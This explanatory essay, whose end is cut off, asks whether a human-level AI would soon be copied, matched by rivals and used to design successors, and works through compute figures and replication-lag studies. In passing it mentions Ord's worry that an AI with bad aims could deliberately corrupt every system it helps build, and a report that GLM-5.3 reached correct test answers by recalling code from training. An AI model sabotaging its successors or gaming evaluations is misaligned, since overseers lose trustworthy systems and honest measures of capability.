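# How human-level AI could be copied, matched by rivals and used to build further AI

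## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Human-level AI means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do from a computer, such as writing software, analysing data or running a research project. Since the 1960s, a number of writers have given reasons to think that the first such system would not remain the only one. Its developer could run many copies at once, other developers could build systems just as good, and these systems could help design better ones. Popular accounts, by contrast, often picture the arrival of human-level AI as one event, with one machine in one laboratory.

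Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Some developer builds a human-level AI.
2. The finished system is software, so the developer can run further copies for the price of the computing they use, and it already owns or rents enough chips for a great many.
3. Other developers have similar methods, chips and staff, and before long at least one of them builds a system of equal ability.
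4. Building AI systems is itself intellectual work that people do from computers, so a human-level AI can do most of it.
5. Developers will put their systems to that work, which will produce more capable systems, and these will do the work better still.
6. Therefore many copies, equals under other owners and AI-designed successors will soon follow the first human-level AI.

These three premises need different kinds of evidence. The number of copies can mostly be calculated from figures about chips. Whether rivals catch up depends on companies and governments, and past cases offer some evidence. Whether AI systems can design better AI systems depends on how hard the remaining research is, which nobody knows in advance. So a reader can accept that human-level AI could be copied but doubt that rivals would match it, or accept both and still expect progress to stall near the human level.

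The conclusion involves three events that differ in who acts and what they need, and using the word "reproduced" for all of them would blur those differences. Copying happens when someone starts another instance of the same system. A copy has the same abilities and faults as the original, and starting one takes chips and a little time. Matching happens when a different developer builds its own system of equal ability. That takes money, staff and months of work, and the resulting system may behave quite differently because its makers chose different data and safeguards. Succession happens when AI systems do the research that leads to a more capable system. This requires discoveries, which no quantity of chips can guarantee.

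Evidence for one of these events is weak evidence for the others. A company that serves millions of users at once has shown that copying is easy, but not that a competitor could build the same system. Theft is hard to classify because a thief who takes the files of a finished system has only copied it, but for everyone else the outcome looks like matching. A second party now controls a human-level AI without having had to learn how to build one.

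### Training, inference and weights

Copying a present-day AI system costs much less than building one because the copy doesn't need to be trained again. The core of such a system is a model, a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). Training is the computation that sets the weights. The model repeatedly makes predictions or attempts tasks, and each time an algorithm scores the results and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have scored better. The developer pays for training once per model. Inference is the computation that runs the trained model, and someone pays for it every time the model answers a question or takes a step in a task. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. A model is called open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

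Compute means both computing work and the chips that supply it. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while one running instance needs only a few dozen. A developer can spread the cost of a training run over every copy it will ever run, whereas a person's education serves only that person, which limits how much it makes sense to spend on it.

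The advantage shrinks when developers raise a model's performance by letting it reason longer about each task, which moves cost from training to inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the more a system's ability depends on long reasoning, the fewer copies the same chips can run. The first human-level systems might even cost more per hour than the people they could replace, in which case copying them would be possible but, for a while, uneconomical.

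### Where the argument comes from

The part about successors is the oldest. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. Good predicted that "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the passage at length and adds that the step can repeat, which Good left implicit. A first AI creates a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than the one before.

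Good describes a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human. That is a much higher bar than human-level AI, so the passage does not by itself show that a system as good as an ordinary engineer would start an intelligence explosion. His word "unquestionably" is also too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that even if machines took over all AI research, progress could still slow down if ideas became harder to find or some other input ran short.

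In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) set a lower threshold, with the feedback loop starting at human level: "AIs would help constructing better AIs, which in turn would help building better AIs". He also noted that once one AI has mastered a field, later AIs can load its program or its "synaptic weight-matrix" (now called its weights) and perform at the same level at once, without repeating the training. A rival without the weights can't do this and has to train a model of its own.

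Five years later, Bostrom (2003) stated the general principle in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Artificial minds are software, he wrote, and can "easily and quickly be copied" if there is hardware to store them. Apart from the hardware, one more copy costs almost nothing. That exception matters a great deal because running a copy takes dozens of expensive chips, although storing it is easy, since a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte disk. Bostrom also allowed that it might be more efficient to concentrate the computing power in a single, greater intellect, in which case cheap copying would not lead to large numbers of copies.

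These papers contain much less about rivals. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence, an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, would quite possibly have no rival, and that getting there from human level might take days. If that is right, nobody has time to match the first developer. Premises 3 and 5 are therefore in tension, because the faster AI systems improve their successors, the less a rival gains by reaching the level the leader had reached some months earlier.

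The process in premise 5 is usually called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues fairly complain that writers use the term inconsistently, with some reserving it for research that AI has fully automated. The broad sense, which is close to Ord's, is more useful here: AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which help build the next. It includes cases where people still do most of the work and cases where the gains soon dwindle. Self-sustaining acceleration is the much stronger claim that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. It holds only if each advance makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the research.

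### What counts as human-level

AI abilities develop unevenly, even within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finished different research tasks without help: 79% of the time for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Anyone asking whether those agents had reached human level at AI research would have to specify which tasks they meant.

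Two groups of researchers have proposed ways to measure human-level AI, which both call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and gives up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A model could score 90 and still lack an ability that most jobs require. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a profile instead of a total. It would place a system on the range of human performance for each of ten mental faculties, based on a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The profile would show whether a system beat the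 median person on all ten faculties, or on nine while falling well short on the last.

Neither measure quite fits the argument about reproduction. A well-educated adult usually cannot do AI research, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they leave out specialised professional know-how, so a system could score 100 and be of little use for building its successor. A system might also be an excellent AI researcher but score below 100 because it is poor at judging music, one of the abilities they test. A definition in terms of work avoids the first problem. The second arises because an AI's abilities can be uneven, which means that AI systems can start to contribute seriously to their successors well before anyone has a human-level AI.

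The unevenness also means that human-level AI has no single arrival date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system ahead of humans in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains. Even when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person in conversation, daily life changed surprisingly little, according to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). Forethought suggests asking, for each job, when a system does it better than people and whether the system then costs more or less than their wages. "The first human-level AI" is best read as shorthand for the period in which AI becomes both better and cheaper than people at most jobs.

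### Why the claim matters for catastrophic risk

Suppose the first developer tests its system at length, guards the weights and refuses dangerous requests. If this remained the only such system, those precautions might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If the argument above holds, they help only for a limited time, because another developer will have an equally capable system after the replication lag, the time between one developer first showing a capability and another matching it. That developer may have tested less or may publish the weights. Safety then depends on the least careful organisation able to build or obtain such a system, so no single company can ensure it by being careful.

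Copying and succession add their own dangers. Copies share their weights, so a flaw in one is present in all of them. With succession, Ord worries that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every system it helps to build. He also expects recursive self-improvement to speed up capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond, and to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. A wider gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, in which case one developer's conduct would matter enormously. The claim that safety cannot rest on one developer therefore depends on premise 3, and is only as strong as the evidence that rivals do catch up.

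People inside the companies have drawn a similar conclusion. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted both a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. A slowdown at OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to carry on. As early as 1998, Bostrom thought that profit, curiosity and ideology might be strong enough to stop any ban from being agreed or enforced.

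### A hypothetical first system

The estimates in later sections share one hypothetical example, in which a developer trains the first human-level AI with 10^27 FLOP over 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the developer's chips must average about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The model has 10^12 active parameters, which are the weights it uses at each step. It reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, so running at 50 tokens a second takes 10^12 × 2 × 50 = 10^14 FLOP per second. This leaves out some computation, such as the extra work of handling very long documents. Fifty tokens a second is more than 2,000 words a minute, far faster than anyone types, although much of that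 output would be intermediate reasoning.

The training figure is about twice the public record. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute behind leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles about every five months. The length of the run is unremarkable, since Epoch AI estimates that training runs stop making economic sense beyond about nine months. Bostrom estimated in 1998 that the human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and the hypothetical copy runs at the bottom of that range. Nothing shows that a model of this size would be human-level. The example assumes it so that readers can work out the consequences, then repeat the calculation with other numbers.

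### The questions to answer

Judging the argument requires answering four questions. The first is how many copies of a human-level AI system its developer could run and how much work they would do, because that determines how much changes on the first day. The second is how soon a rival would have an equal system, which determines how long the first developer's choices are the only ones that matter. The third is how much it would cost to match the system, which largely determines whether a handful of companies, any rich state, or thousands of smaller groups could do it. The fourth and hardest is whether the systems can advance AI research themselves, and keep doing so once the easier improvements are gone.

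## How many copies the first developer could run

A developer that has just trained a human-level AI usually still has the chips used to train it. The standard estimate assumes that the developer switches all of them to inference, which means running copies of the AI. Dividing the compute used in training by the compute one copy needs each second gives the number of seconds one copy could run on that amount of compute. Because many copies can run at once, the total is conveniently expressed in copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running for one year.

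Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a well-known version of this calculation in 2022. He wanted to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity by weight of numbers. Adapting figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that one copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second:

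10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million copy-years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Both inputs were rough. His training figure is 2,000 times the largest run publicly known by mid-2026, so the 300 million is not suitable as a forecast for a system built soon.

The hypothetical first system has the same running cost as Karnofsky's and a thousandth of the training compute, so it yields a thousandth as many copy-years:

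10^27 ÷ 10^14 = 10^13 seconds ≈ 317,000 copy-years

The training run lasted 100 days. The same chips could then run about 1.2 million copies for as long as the developer kept the chips.

Only the ratio of training compute to running compute matters here, and it tends to rise with the size of the model. The computer scientist Boaz Barak explained in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) that a larger model needs proportionally more training data, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while running compute grows in proportion to size. If human-level AI needed ten times as many active parameters as the hypothetical system has, training would take 10^29 FLOP and each copy 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips that finished that training run in 100 days could then run 12 million copies. The developer of a system that needed a larger model could therefore run more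 copies at the start, although fewer organisations could afford to build it.

### What real chips deliver

Chips do less useful arithmetic in inference than in training, but the division assumes they do the same amount. In training, they process long stretches of text in parallel, but in inference the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory, so they spend much of their time waiting.

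Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how far real output falls below the theoretical maximum for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The estimate uses a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with a peak speed of 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Writing a token takes about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so the rack could write about 11 million tokens a second at peak speed. After fitting its throughput model to 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimated about 400,000, which is 28 times fewer. Much of the gap arises because the chips must also process the input, and each request in the estimate had 8,000 tokens to read and only 1,000 to write.

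Training also runs below peak speed, so the correction should be smaller than 28. If the hypothetical run averaged a fifth of that peak, which is plausible because training usually needs more precise and therefore slower arithmetic, the correction is a factor of between five and six. That reduces the estimate from 1.2 million copies to about 200,000.

Longer inputs reduce the number of copies further. When each request has 128,000 tokens to read, as can happen when an AI system works on a large software project, Epoch AI's estimate for all of Nvidia's chips of that generation drops from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. The same fortyfold drop would leave the hypothetical developer with about 5,000 copies. That figure is probably too low if each copy stays on one project, because the system can store the results of its earlier reading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*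 lists a price of $8 per million tokens of new input to GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's leading model, and $0.40 per million for input that the system has already processed and stored.

The first developer could therefore run between a few thousand and about a million copies of the hypothetical system, depending mostly on how much each copy has to read. Newer chips are easing the memory problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

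### Why doubling the compute more than doubles the output

The number of copies is calculated for a fixed system, but a developer with more chips can also train a better one. Epoch AI calls the result "train once, deploy many" and derives it from two assumptions. Let T be the compute used for training, I the compute used for inference, and f(T, I) the amount of work the system produces.

The first assumption is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. In symbols, f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the work done per unit of inference compute.

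The second is that a developer can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, without changing the output. It can use less compute at inference by training a small model for longer than usual or on the outputs of a stronger model. It can also use less compute for training and more at inference, by having the model reason at length or try a problem several times and keep the best answer. If cutting training compute by a factor of x requires x^c times as much inference compute, then f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c). Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

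Setting x equal to T in the second assumption gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first assumption. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, which is 4 if c is 1 and about 2.8 if c is 0.5.

Epoch AI illustrates the case of c = 1 with four models:

| Model | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Output, with A = 1 |
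|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 |

Model D uses twice the total compute of model A and does four times the work, because it has twice the inference compute and each unit does twice as much. A human workforce has no close equivalent, since doubling the number of workers doesn't make each of them better educated. Human economies get their increasing returns from research instead, and an economy of AI workers would get those returns too.

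In practice, developers can trade training compute for inference compute over a few factors of ten at most. A developer that doubles both can still more than double its output, because their ratio stays constant and the trade needs to work only near that ratio. But this can't continue indefinitely. No model can write a token with less than about one FLOP, and the formula implies that the compute needed per token would eventually fall below that. For any given kind of work, there must therefore be a point beyond which more training brings no further gain and doubling all compute only doubles output.

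### Whether the developer could afford the copies

The division assumes that a developer able to pay for the training run can pay the same amount again for inference, but a developer that rents its chips may have little money left after training. At the rental prices Barak used in 2022, a dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP, so the hypothetical run would cost about $1 billion, or $10 million a day. If the developer had only $10 million left, it could rent the same chips for one more day, or run 12,000 copies for 100 days, before any correction for inefficiency.

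This shortage would probably not last. Investors who put a billion dollars into a speculative project would have much better reason to put in another billion once it had worked. Budgets are also growing quickly. The cost of leading training runs rises about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, the hypothetical run would cost about nine days' spending.

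Competing uses for the chips are a more lasting constraint. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to supply them is growing only 3.4-fold. A chip running a human-level copy can't also serve existing customers or train the next model. The estimate of 1.2 million copies is therefore an upper limit, which a developer would approach only if it thought the copies were worth more than any other use of the chips.

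Barak expected that creating many copies would be hard, because storing the weights of a leading model already took dozens of chips in 2022. But copies can share one set of stored weights. In Epoch AI's model of the 72-chip rack, reading the weights from memory takes about 0.87 milliseconds for each step of writing, however many requests are in progress, and each request adds only about half a microsecond of further memory traffic. Total output keeps rising until the rack is handling about 870 requests at once, or 130 if each comes with 25,000 tokens to read. At 870 requests, each one occupies less than a tenth of a chip. Barak's point still holds for anyone who wants a single copy, since even that requires enough chips to store all the weights, but it doesn't limit a developer that wants thousands.

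The most serious objection is that a copy could cost more than the worker it replaces. Barak also estimated this cost. People speak about 150 words a minute, or roughly 10,000 tokens an hour, and he assumed that a dollar would buy at best 10,000 tokens from a model with a trillion parameters. Simulating a person's speech would then cost about $1 an hour. But people think more than they say, and a reliable system might have to make many attempts and choose the best, so he raised the estimate to between $10 and $100 an hour for each trillion parameters. He thought human-level AI might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters, and judged the cost already "tight" at 10 trillion and too high at 100 trillion.

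In late 2026, OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, a copy that writes 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour, costs $7.20 an hour for output. If it also reads 25 tokens for every token it writes, a typical ratio for coding agents, the reading adds $1.80 an hour when the system has already stored all the input and $36 when all of it is new. The total is between $9 and $43 an hour, which is less than many skilled people in rich countries cost.

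GPT-6.2 Astra isn't a human-level system, so none of this settles what one would cost. If a system reached human level only by making 100 attempts at every task, each finished task would cost 100 times as much, and the 1.2 million copies would do the work of 12,000. The available evidence suggests that progress hasn't depended on such high spending per task. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked whether recent gains in capability disappear when only systems below a set fraction of the human cost are counted. Capability still doubled about every three months under the strictest limits. The group warns that AI systems may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make them look cheaper than they are. Some employers will also pay a great deal for speed or extra output. OpenAI says its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, at list prices, in October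 2026.

### How fast running costs fall

If the first human-level copies cost more than people, how long that lasted would depend on how fast the price fell. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

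How fast prices fall depends on what one measures. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary far more, from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Prices can also fall because a company accepts a smaller profit or sells at a loss. Only the part of the decline that comes from using less compute lets the same chips run more copies.

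All these figures are for capabilities that some model already has, so they are a poor guide to the price of a new capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had token prices 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently. In November, Artificial Analysis found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

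The most capable model can cost much more to run than one that is slightly less capable. In June, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 at a cost of $3.25 per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 56 at $1.78. Fable 5 scored four points higher but cost over 80 percent more per task. Developers also tend to spend what they save on making the next model more capable, often by letting it reason for longer. An earlier version of *The Price of Progress* found that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, even though it had become much cheaper to reach some fixed levels of performance.

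The first human-level AI will be the newest capability of its time, so its first users will pay the introductory price. Reducing the price of a 2026 model 13-fold a year until 2029 gives the cost of that same model in 2029, not the cost of a human-level copy.

The trend suggests that a high introductory price would not last long. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by 66 percent a quarter, compared with 32 percent a quarter two years later. At the early pace, a human-level copy that cost $100 an hour at launch would cost $34 after three months and about $12 after six. The pattern might not hold for a system that can do almost any job, because demand for it might be large enough to keep prices up.

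### Whether many copies do many times the work

The formula for output also assumes that a million copies do a million times as much work as one. Epoch AI lists this among its unrealistic assumptions, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy gets a certain kind of question wrong 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three copies is wrong only about 0.7 percent of the time. If the copies all err on the same questions, the vote is still wrong 5 percent of the time, however many copies vote. Errors also build up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of completing 20 steps without an error.

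Copies vary somewhat, since a model generates its words partly at random and a developer can give each copy different instructions. This variation is useful when the developer can easily recognise a good answer. AlphaCode, an AI system for programming contests that Barak discusses, generated millions of candidate programs for a problem and filtered them down to ten. A developer has no similar way to filter candidate decisions about business strategy.

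The other reason is that copies have to wait for one another. Engineers who divide computations among processors use a rule called Amdahl's law: if a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times faster than one worker could. A million copies answering a million customers would barely affect each other, but if they were all writing one program, they would spend much of their time reading each other's work, which is also the expensive part of inference. Research probably falls between these cases, and each added researcher contributes less than the last.

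Diminishing returns weaken the train-once-deploy-many result but don't necessarily overturn it. Assume still that a developer can trade training compute (T) for inference compute (I), but that output grows only as (I × T^c)^λ, where λ is below 1 because the copies get in each other's way. Doubling all compute then multiplies output by 2^(λ(1 + c)). If c is 1, output still more than doubles as long as λ is above one half. With λ at 0.7, it would grow about 2.6-fold. If λ is below one half, output less than doubles because the crowding outweighs the benefit of better training.

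### Turning copies into workers

One copy may do more or less work than one employee, depending on how many hours it runs, how fast it works and how much of the job it can complete, but people often read an estimate of copies as a number of employees.

Working hours are the easiest difference to correct for. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Shulman points out that an AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year and spends none of its career in school or retirement. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so one copy can work the hours of more than four employees. The 1.2 million copies would work as many hours as about 5 million people, and the more cautious figure of 200,000 copies would match the hours of about 900,000.

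Speed is harder to judge. The hypothetical copy writes about 15 times as fast as a person speaks, but it loses that advantage if only one token in 15 ends up in the finished work.

The largest uncertainty is how much of a job each copy can complete. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A human-level AI would pass such a test by definition, but the systems just before it would not, so a million copies of one of those systems would not do the work of a million employees. If a system can do 80 percent of the tasks in a job, someone still has to find out which 20 percent it got wrong and then do them. With a million copies running, that checking could occupy more people than any company employs.

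## How soon other developers match a new capability

The first developer to build human-level AI will be the only one to have it until someone steals the weights or builds an equal system. Nobody can yet measure how long it would take to build an equal system (the replication lag), but several groups have measured the lag for lesser capabilities. Their studies nearly always compare open-weight models with the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Most results fall between three and ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in method.

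Measuring the lag between two developers requires a threshold, such as a score of 50 percent on some benchmark, and the dates when each first released a model that reached it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which reached several of the same scores, on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those thresholds was 4.3 months.

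*How far behind are open models?* uses this case as its example and repeats the calculation across 17 benchmarks, with a threshold at roughly every five percentage points. Few benchmarks test every important model, so the researchers used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to discard any threshold that an untested model would probably have reached first, and overruled some of its decisions. This left about 110 lags. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

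### Looking back and looking forward

All these figures are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leading developers reached the level that followers have reached now. Anyone preparing for a dangerous new capability wants to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long followers will take to reach today's frontier, but that can't be measured until they reach it.

Suppose the leaders reach level 1 in January, level 2 in April and level 3 in July, while the followers reach level 1 in June and level 2 in December. In December, the followers are at level 2, which the leaders reached eight months earlier and passed five months earlier. Either number is a reasonable backward-looking gap, and researchers use both. The forward-looking gap for level 3 is at least five months and could be much longer, because the followers have not reached it yet.

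The two kinds of gap can differ most after a sudden jump. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. But in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

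### Three estimates from Epoch AI

Two of Epoch AI's estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models since January 2023. On average, open-weight models reached a given score 3.5 months after closed models did, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap closed temporarily in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model.

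In May 2026 Epoch AI changed how it measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was no better, within statistical error. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

Both estimates shorten the lag by counting a slightly lower score as a match. In the first, DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4 even though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. In the second, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted a match if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

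The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about 7 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). If "matched" means "equalled", six or seven months is therefore the better estimate for early 2026.

The third estimate, from October 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

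The first two estimates, of three and four months, used different methods, and the third, of six or seven months, measured a different ability, so together they don't show that the gap is widening. Within cyber, AISI found that it had narrowed. Its internal tests had put open-weight models from January to September 2025 six to ten months behind, compared with four to seven months for those from 2026. Other testers disagree with Epoch AI about GLM-5.3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that it was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The gap is therefore uncertain by two or three months even for a single model in a single field.

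### Whether each generation catches up in half the time

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with leading closed models has halved with each era of language models. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, they identify three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and choose different benchmarks for each. They measure how long open-weight models took to reach the combined score of the era's first leading closed model.

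In the first era, open-weight models took about 17 months to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched in July 2024. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the era of agents.

The middle figure depends on which model counts as the match. The original R1 was still 12 points behind o1-preview on the combined score used by Cloutier and colleagues, so they count the improved R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 instead. If the original R1 counts, as it does in *How far behind are open models?*, the sequence becomes 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, and the halving disappears. The last figure is also disputable, because open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Three data points are too few to establish a rate of decline,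 especially when two of them are disputable.

*How far behind are open models?* instead finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. Both findings could be right, because Cloutier and colleagues time only the catch-up with the model that opens each era, and leaders go on to release better ones. They also report that leading developers released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. The catch-up times of 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months therefore equal about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 release intervals. Followers now catch up sooner, but the number of releases by which they trail has not fallen, which matters if progress speeds up.

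### Why measured lags can be too short or too long

Followers can raise their scores on a public benchmark by training on tasks that closely resemble it. This probably explains much of why they appear to be four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open-weight Kimi K3 could score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on tests they had selected themselves, but they preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

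Models can also remember the answers to a test. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, the model was helped by code it recalled from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Recall therefore inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and it distorts the lag between them only to the extent that it helps one group more.

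Some errors exaggerate the gap. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host Chinese open-weight models, and faults in the hosting can lower the models' scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which may have raised its own models' scores. The real gap could be shorter than eight to ten months for the abilities those benchmarks test, but it could still be longer for ordinary work, because large closed developers have more customers to learn from and less reason to concentrate on benchmarks.

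Release dates introduce another error, since a developer may hold a finished model for months. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also calculate that Anthropic released Fable about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. The time during which only the leader had a capability is the measured lag plus the leader's delay, minus the follower's delay. If the measured lag is four months, the leader waits 114 days and the follower waits two weeks, the leader has the capability alone for a little over seven months.

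The first developer's precautions are the only ones that matter until another developer has the capability, even if it hasn't released it. If a company kept a human-level AI for internal use, its lead might not be visible at all, because outsiders wouldn't know when it began.

### Closed rivals are often closer

The rival in premise 3 may well keep its weights private. The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's May data allow the same calculation for such rivals.

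OpenAI released GPT-5, which has an ECI score of 150.0, on 7 August 2025. Google passed that score after 3.4 months with Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic took 3.6 months to match it if Claude Opus 4.5's score of 149.9 is close enough to count, and six months, until Claude Opus 4.6, if it isn't. The Chinese company Moonshot passed it after 8.4 months with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro's score with GPT-5.2 just 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out.

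These scores have error margins of several points, so the exact order means little. But the example suggests that a second company could have a human-level AI well before anyone can download one. A second company might use the same safeguards as the first, whereas anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

### How uneven matching is

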